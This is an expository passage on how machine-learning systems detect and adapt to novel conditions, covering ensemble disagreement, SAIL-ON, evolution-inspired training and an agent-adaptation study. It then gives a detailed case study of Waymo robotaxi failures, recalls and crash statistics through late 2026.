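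In an experiment that supports this account, researchers blurred the object in each photograph to see which features responded to it, and found that the total came mostly from features that respond to something familiar. Dietterich concludes that detecting a winged elephant requires a measure of distance or a model of which features normally occur together. Either would still need features that respond to the wings, which he hopes foundation models will supply. Holder and colleagues describe another approach from the special issue, which first sets aside images that seem not to fit any known class and then looks for new features that separate them from the known classes.

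### Disagreement among models

Developers can also train several models on the same data from different random starting points and check whether they agree. Let $p_m$ be the probabilities that model $m$ assigns to the possible answers, $\bar p$ the average over all $M$ models, and $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$ the entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. The disagreement is

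$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

If every model gives a 50% chance of "bicycle" and 50% of "pedestrian", both terms equal 1 and the disagreement is zero. The matching predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous. If half the models instead give a 100% chance of "bicycle" and the rest give a 100% chance of "pedestrian", the average is still 50–50, but the disagreement is 1. In that case the training data has not settled how to classify the image, which suggests that the image may be unfamiliar.

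However, models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. The FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones started from different random weights, but all of them predicted a much milder Hurricane Lee than the real one, so disagreement between them would have given little warning. Disagreement is most useful when the training data leaves several answers open.

### Revising the model or asking for help

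Several SAIL-ON agents compared what happened with what their model had predicted, and changed the model when the two differed. CartPole is a simple example. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) describes an agent that simulates pushing the cart left and pushing it right, then chooses the push expected to keep the pole closer to upright. The simulation uses fixed values, such as those for gravity and the masses of the cart and pole, and any mismatch between these values and the world is a novelty.

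An agent that can revise its model would look for values that better fit its recent observations. If the pole falls faster than predicted, it might raise its estimate of gravity. But if the real cause is wind and the model has no value for wind, the agent can only pick the least bad value for gravity. Coltrane, one of the systems in the special issue, searches for small changes to the program that describes its world, so it can also add some kinds of missing rules, though only those it can express in that program.

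When an agent cannot repair its model, it can stop or ask a person. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%. This rule depends on a good estimate of that chance, and an unknown unknown can make the estimate badly wrong. Stopping also has to be safe, and a racing drone, for example, cannot pause in mid-air to wait for advice. Developers can reduce the need for such decisions by keeping a system out of unfamiliar conditions, as Waymo does by restricting where its robotaxis may drive.

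People can miss warnings too. Dietterich imagines a pedestrian who sees an automated car coming and jumps out of the way. The car records that it kept the required two metres from everyone and reports no problem. Learning from this near miss would require working out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved. Once a problem is found, some repairs are straightforward, such as collecting examples of a new kind of object and retraining. Others may require new sensors or new variables in the model, and Dietterich recommends keeping the whole design process ready for such cases.

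### An argument from evolution

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that the problem comes from how researchers define reinforcement learning itself. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. In the standard formulation, an agent learns to maximise its expected reward in a fixed environment and is then used in that same environment. This goal does not reward the agent for coping with situations that the environment does not contain.

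Researchers have relaxed these assumptions in many ways, but Lehman and colleagues think that each still requires someone to anticipate the future. In domain randomization, developers choose what varies. When they train an agent to learn new tasks quickly, they choose the range of tasks. The best agent for that range only has to identify which familiar kind of task it faces, and never has to learn how to handle an unfamiliar kind.

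They also object to how the standard formulation treats time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000 as much as an immediate one. Training also usually divides experience into separate episodes, so a robot can learn to finish slightly faster by wearing out its motors. Training a single agent also does not show the risk that thousands of copies will fail together in the same rare weather.

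Optimisation can make this worse by removing slack. An aircraft that carries just enough fuel for its route is normally efficient, but it is in serious trouble if something unusual happens. Lehman and colleagues also don't expect a neural network's ability to generalise to solve the problem. It is still sensible not to eat a new mushroom, even if it looks like a blend of several edible ones.

They argue that evolution, by contrast, has no model of the future but keeps producing varied organisms, each in effect a bet on how to survive. As organisms change, they create new problems for one another, and lineages that cannot cope die out. Evolution can also alter any part of an organism, including how it learns. Zebra mussels from Europe had not evolved in the North American Great Lakes, but they spread rapidly once ships carried them there.

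Lehman and colleagues call this approach "diversify-and-filter" and contrast it with the "anticipate-and-train" approach of most machine learning. They suggest, for example, training many different policies that do well in ordinary conditions, then discarding those that fail in unusual ones. Developers could also train competing language models on data in the order people produced it, and keep those that performed best on the data that came next.

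The criticism of the standard formulation is largely right, but the example of evolution is weaker, because people notice the mussels that took over a lake and overlook the species that died in the ballast tanks. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which went extinct after more than 200 million years. Evolution produces robust organisms by letting others die, and a car manufacturer cannot accept such deaths among its customers. Those failures would be acceptable in a simulator, but someone has to build the surprises into it. Lehman and colleagues know of no simulated world of evolving creatures that researchers have tested for this kind of robustness.

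### What training and adaptation can do

A system trained on a limited formulation of a problem can handle conditions that the formulation left out. ANYmal learned to walk by reinforcement learning on rigid simulated ground, yet it crossed mud and snow. OpenAI's robot hand used its memory to adapt partly to a frozen joint. Lehman and colleagues conceded that very broad training data has given foundation models a wide range of useful behaviour. They cited the ARC puzzles as evidence of what such models still lacked, but GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since made that example much less convincing.

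In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) develop a mathematical model in which an agent's list of possible states can grow. When the agent reaches a state that is not on the list, it adds the state and gives it the average of its estimates for the known ones. They prove that the total reward lost while the agent learns grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks.

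This shows that reinforcement learning can leave some room for unknown unknowns. But the proof assumes that the available actions never change, that unknown states are probably no more valuable than the average known one, and that every episode starts from the same familiar state. The agent also has to recognise when a state is new. For example, a car that cannot tell a road with an ambulance from an ordinary road would never add anything to its list.

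*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a more cautious agent that prepares for the worst case within a range. In one example, the agent chooses between two options whose chances of giving a reward can change unpredictably at every step. The first option's chance always stays between 30% and 70%, and the second's between 40% and 80%. The agent picks the second because its worst case is better, and keeps picking it even if the first has been giving rewards more often. This protects the agent against a hostile environment, but someone has to specify the ranges in advance.

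The most direct evidence on adaptation comes from Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They gave language-model agents command-line tasks and secretly changed something the agents relied on. For example, a folder where an agent would normally save its results might become read-only. A pipeline built on GPT-5.5 found these assumptions by examining successful attempts, broke one at a time, and checked that the old solution failed while another still worked. The table gives success rates on 140 pairs of tasks, with five attempts at each task:

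| Model | Original task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

Agents that did better on the original tasks did not always adapt better to the changes. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the changes but about 12 points lower after them. GPT-5.5's score is probably inflated, because the researchers kept only changes that it had overcome at least once.

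Telling the agents exactly what had changed, without saying how to respond, recovered 71.7% of the loss on average. Even without being told, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker models more often repeated what had just failed. The benefit of telling agents what had changed seems to conflict with SAIL-ON's finding that characterizing a novelty did not help. The likely explanation is that a label such as "environment" gives an agent little idea of what to do next, unlike a statement such as "this folder is read-only".

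Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on equal numbers of tasks:

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half original, half changed | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| Same mix, with the agent naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Practice on ordinary tasks improved the model mostly on ordinary tasks. Practice with changes more than doubled its success on new changed tasks, and having it label each action, for example as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, helped further. But the same pipeline generated the changes for training and testing, so this is still a case of anticipating changes and training for them. On changed tasks from a harder collection, practice with changes raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

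Broad training and adaptation during use can therefore narrow the gap considerably when the agent can see that its approach has failed and try another. Singh and colleagues tested single changes in fairly short tasks that could all still be solved. This kind of adaptation helps much less when a mistake produces no error message, or when the first failure does lasting damage.

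## Waymo's robotaxis

A car on a public road may get no warning that it is making a mistake, and it cannot undo a crash. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, which makes it the biggest test so far of whether simulation and pretraining can prepare a system for such conditions. By August 2026, its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

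### From recorded drives to generated scenes

Waymo relies on *closed-loop* simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the driving software. The simplest way to test new software is to replay a recorded drive and see what the software would have done, but Waymo considers such replays insufficient. The other vehicles in a replay move exactly as they did in the recording, so if the new software brakes earlier than the old, for example, the car behind will not slow down. Closed-loop simulation also makes reinforcement learning possible, because an agent can learn from an action only if the simulation shows its consequences.

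Engineers can alter a recording by adding vehicles, changing the traffic lights or redrawing the road. Changing the car's own route is harder, because the simulator must produce images from places the recording car never went. Methods that reconstruct a scene from recorded images fail when the new route differs too much from the recorded one.

In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates the missing views. It adapts Genie 3, the Google DeepMind world model in which SIMA 2 also practised. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar readings, which are three-dimensional point clouds made by measuring distances with laser pulses. This adaptation is transfer learning applied to the simulator itself. For example, the model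 learned what an elephant looks like from the videos and how one would appear to a Waymo car's sensors from the further training.

Engineers can change what the car does in a scene, for instance to test whether it could safely have kept driving where it actually yielded. They can also rearrange the road and the other traffic, or set the time of day, the weather or an entire scene by describing it in words. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a lion, a truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

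The announcement contained no benchmark results and did not report how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar, or whether practice in these scenes improved the cars' driving. The match is hardest to check for rare events, where the model is most useful. Waymo can compare a simulated rainy street with thousands of real ones, but it probably has no lidar recording of an elephant to compare with a simulated one.

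### How road experience returns to training

Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, far more than engineers could review. The company built an AI "critic" that looks for unsafe or illegal driving and rough braking, both on the road and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Engineers then concentrate on the most complex cases. Human drivers learn mostly from their own mistakes, but Waymo can turn one car's mistake into a simulated scene with many variations and send the corrected software to the whole fleet.

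Two other parts of the system could catch errors that remain after training. Detailed maps show what to expect on the road, which leaves more computing power for anything new, such as a detour. A separate onboard program checks each planned path against the laws of physics and traffic rules, and can block it.

All of these safeguards depend on a person or model having learned what counts as a mistake. The critic would have the same trouble as Dietterich's imaginary car, which recorded no problem because the pedestrian had jumped out of the way.

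### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Waymo publishes comparisons between its cars and human drivers. In November 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). A year later it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

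Waymo computed these percentages itself. If its cars have $k$ crashes in $m$ miles, and human drivers would have had $r_h$ crashes per mile in their place, the reduction is

$$1 - \frac{k/m}{r_h}.$$

Waymo can count $k$ and $m$, but has to estimate $r_h$ from the records of other drivers. Suppose its cars have 0.72 injury crashes per million miles. The reduction is 82% if the human rate is 4 per million, but only 64% if it is 2 per million.

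The baseline therefore has to match the robotaxis' driving conditions as closely as possible. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a baseline with a different share of freeway miles would distort the result. If people keep driving through storms while the robotaxis stay parked, a baseline that includes those storms favours the robotaxis. People often do not report small bumps, which can bias the comparison against the robotaxis. Waymo describes its benchmarks as statistically comparable, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

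The Los Angeles Times calculated from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling and that the vast majority of incidents caused no injuries (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). These findings support the claim that the cars are improving, but they do not test the 95% figure, which requires a comparison with human drivers.

Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to November 19, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). This share doesn't show how Waymo's crash risk compares with that of other companies, because it doesn't account for how many miles each company drove.

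The crash statistics also leave out important failures that don't cause a collision, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance or driving through a closed lane.

### Recalls

In a US recall, a company reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and undertakes to fix it. Waymo owns its cars and usually makes the fix by changing the software or restricting where they drive, so a recall need not take any car off the road. Its recalls since NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) have been:

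| Filed | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting chains and gates |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving past stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Entering flooded lanes |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway work zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving in closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off after an officer had signalled to stop |

The numbers rise mainly because the fleet grew. None of these hazards would surprise a human driver, and Waymo's engineers must have known about all of them.

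### The San Francisco power cut

One of the largest disruptions did not lead to a recall. On a Saturday in December 2025, a substation fire cut power to more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, describes the disruption.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as an all-way stop. Many instead stayed stopped, as they had learned to do in any unclear situation, and sent remote staff more requests for help than they could handle. Robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed a fire crew on its way to the burning substation. Waymo suspended the service after the mayor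 demanded it.

Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights and written a rule for them. The weakness seems to have been in the fallback of asking operators for help, which worked only while few cars needed it at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request every ten hours, and each request takes an operator three minutes. That makes 100 requests an hour, or five hours of work, so ten operators are busy half the time. If a power cut makes each car send a request every half hour, there are 2,000 requests and 100 hours of work each hour, and the same ten operators can handle only a tenth of it.

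Lehman and colleagues had warned that thousands of copies of one agent could fail together, a problem that testing one simulated car at a dark junction would not reveal. This has happened to the Chinese company Baidu as well as to Waymo. In April 2026, at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in one city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

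### Slowing down and driving into the water

On April 20, 2026, floodwater swept away an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected water that it might not be able to cross, and it slowed down but kept going.

The car had detected the danger, so bad perception alone cannot explain this failure. It may have misjudged the water's depth, but it also responded wrongly to water it had registered as possibly impassable. Waymo gave no technical cause in the filing, but it limited the defect to "higher speed roadways", which suggests one possible explanation.

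Let $p$ be the estimated probability that the water is impassable, $C$ the cost of driving into impassable water, and $c$ the cost of stopping when the water is in fact shallow. Stopping is the better choice if $pC > (1-p)c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{C + c}.$$

On a quiet street, needless stopping does little harm. If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad, the car should stop whenever $p$ is above 1/51, or about 2%. On a fast road, another vehicle may run into a car that stops. If that makes needless stopping ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%. A car that puts the probability at 10% would then stop on the quiet street but drive on along the fast road. If these harms are weighted badly, a car whose software detects floods well can still drive into them. This explanation is a guess that fits the filing, but other faults would fit it too.

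Waymo also knew that roads could flood, having shown its simulated flood two months earlier. But that scene was a cul-de-sac with still water and no through traffic, where stopping is safe. Software could learn the right response there and still choose the wrong one on a fast road. The public record does not show which scenes Waymo used to train its driving software, or whether any of them included floods. It is therefore impossible to tell from the accident whether simulation training failed to transfer or did not include the right situation.

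On the day of the accident, Waymo introduced limits on driving where and when floods seemed likely. But its cars drove onto flooded roads again during storms in May, and it suspended service in six cities. One car in Atlanta stopped in water nearly up to its headlights. By October, Waymo was saying it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

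On November 18, San Francisco had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but at least five still got stuck on flooded streets (Infobae, *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados*, 2026). One passenger sat in a flooded junction for half an hour before remote operators moved the car to the side. Waymo paused the service that morning and resumed it the next day.

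Most of the San Francisco reports describe cars that stopped and blocked traffic, while the San Antonio car failed to stop. Lowering the threshold for stopping would produce this pattern, with fewer failures to stop but more blocked traffic. Waymo has not said whether it made such a change, and at least one of the San Francisco cars seems to have broken down in the water.

### Cones and closed lanes

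Waymo's trouble with freeway work zones also began in April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company described six cases in Phoenix, five on one day, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into a work zone. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

Waymo said that in the Bay Area cases the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. More training on pictures of cones might correct the first fault but would not correct the second.

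Waymo took its cars off freeways and changed the software to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority, and slow down if the car might already be in one. It also improved its handling of planned closures. The Phoenix work had been scheduled in advance, so the cars could have had the information before they set out. Waymo installed the new software between June 16 and June 29, and restarted freeway trips on June 25.

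The problem came back in the autumn, with eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On November 5, three cars entered a work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 drove onto the shoulder, trying to get past police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

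California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11 and announced the ban six days later. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents followed Waymo's corrective action in the spring. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in every other state. It filed the recall of 4,488 vehicles on November 19 and still had no permanent remedy at the end of the month.

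The company said that nobody was hurt in the closed lanes and that its cars hit nothing. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but five cars in Phoenix made the same mistake on one day, as did seven in the Bay Area in May and three near Burlingame in November. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat an error until someone intervenes.

### Forgetting an instruction

The other recall of November 19 concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises the filing. On May 8, a Waymo car stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

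A person would have remembered the officer's instruction after the officer disappeared from view, and the car's model of its surroundings should have retained it too. Uber's software had a related fault in Tempe, where it discarded the pedestrian's past positions each time it reclassified her. Waymo began installing an update in September and finished on November 6.

The school-bus recall also involved Waymo cars that stopped correctly but then drove on before the bus had turned off its flashing red lights or pulled in its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). US drivers must wait while the lights are flashing and the arm is out, because children may be crossing. In the same passage of the report, Waymo mentions features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, so one rule may have overridden another here as well.

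Waymo said it had repaired the affected cars by November 17, 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported another violation, the twentieth of the school year, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 vehicles to determine whether the repair had worked. Most of the violations under review had happened after the repair.

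The work-zone filing explicitly describes conflicts between priorities, which are a plausible cause of the school-bus and flood failures too. If so, training on each hazard separately would not be enough. One hundred hazards form 4,950 pairs, and the right response to a pair may differ from the right response to either hazard alone. A simulator such as the Waymo World Model could generate many of these combinations, but engineers would still have to decide what the car should do in each.

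### Limiting where and when the cars drive

Waymo first responded to the San Antonio flood by changing the conditions in which its cars may drive, without any new training. The filing's term for these conditions is the approved scope of operation, though engineers usually say *operational design domain*. Within hours, the company tightened its weather rules and edited its maps to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. All 3,791 vehicles had the new limits the same day.

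Such limits work even if nobody yet understands the fault, because a car that stays out of a flood cannot misjudge its depth. Waymo also uses them for conditions it has not mastered. It opened in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its cars in snow two months later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

Limits can fail when conditions change faster than the company reacts. The May storms caught cars on flooded roads despite the new rules, and the rain of November 18 caught others before the service stopped. When more storms approached San Francisco, Waymo withdrew its cars at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the expected flooding. Withdrawing cars early is much safer, but it relies on a forecast. A power cut may come without one, and a work crew can close a lane at short notice.

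A limit also protects only against a danger that someone has already identified, such as a second flood. It leaves the underlying fault in place, so NHTSA (2026) wrote to Waymo that the flood filing still lacked a proper remedy and asked for an amended filing.

When the cars stay out of difficult conditions, they also collect no data there, which is a drawback for a system that learns from experience. Waymo partly avoids this by continuing to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. Practicing in real floods would be dangerous and expensive, so simulation is probably the best source of training data for them. The lack of evidence on how realistic the simulated flood scenes are therefore matters more.

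### A good average and repeated failures

Waymo's crash record and its list of failures are easy to reconcile. Let $w_i$ be the share of miles that a car drives in conditions of type $i$, and $r_i$ its crash rate in those conditions. Its overall rate is

$$\bar r = \sum_i w_i r_i.$$

Suppose that on ordinary roads human drivers have 5 injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 1. Suppose also that one mile in 10 million is flooded, and that human drivers have an injury crash on 10% of flooded miles and robotaxis on 50%. The overall rates are then 5.01 and 1.05 per million miles, so robotaxis still have 79% fewer injury crashes, although they are five times as likely as human drivers to crash in a flood.

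For someone choosing a ride across town on a dry day, the average is the more useful figure. Even if Waymo's baseline is too generous, its claimed advantage is large enough to remain after a considerable correction. The average is much less informative about open settings, where rare conditions matter most. According to GSMinfo, the San Francisco mayor's office thinks that robotaxis work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones, and the city now keeps them away from large events. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, told CBS News that self-driving cars should have to meet a higher standard than human drivers.

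Even 200 million miles give only limited information about rare events. If a type of event occurs at random, on average $\lambda$ times per mile, the probability of not meeting it in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is about $3/n$. So an event that Waymo's cars had never met in 200 million miles could plausibly occur as often as once every 67 million miles. If the fleet drove 4 million miles a week, it would meet such an event about every 17 weeks. There may be many types of event this rare. Past miles are an even weaker guide when the cars move into new cities and onto freeways.

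Most of Waymo's known failures, however, involved hazards its cars had met before, such as school buses, floods and work zones. The company had announced a remedy for each, yet incidents continued. This is the most troubling part of the record, because if a developer cannot reliably correct a fault that it has seen, reported and trained against, its success in ordinary traffic gives little reason to expect that its cars will handle a hazard it has never considered. In Waymo's favour, few of these incidents hurt anyone, and the company often restricted its service before a regulator required it to.

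The DMV will lift the freeway ban only after Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. By the same calculation, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied encounters in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a car mishandles fewer than one work zone in 1,000. Seven cars passing the same cones would not count as seven separate encounters, and a major software change would partly restart the count. Simulation could supply thousands of encounters overnight, but the DMV could rely on them only if Waymo also showed that its cars behave the same way at real work zones as in simulation.
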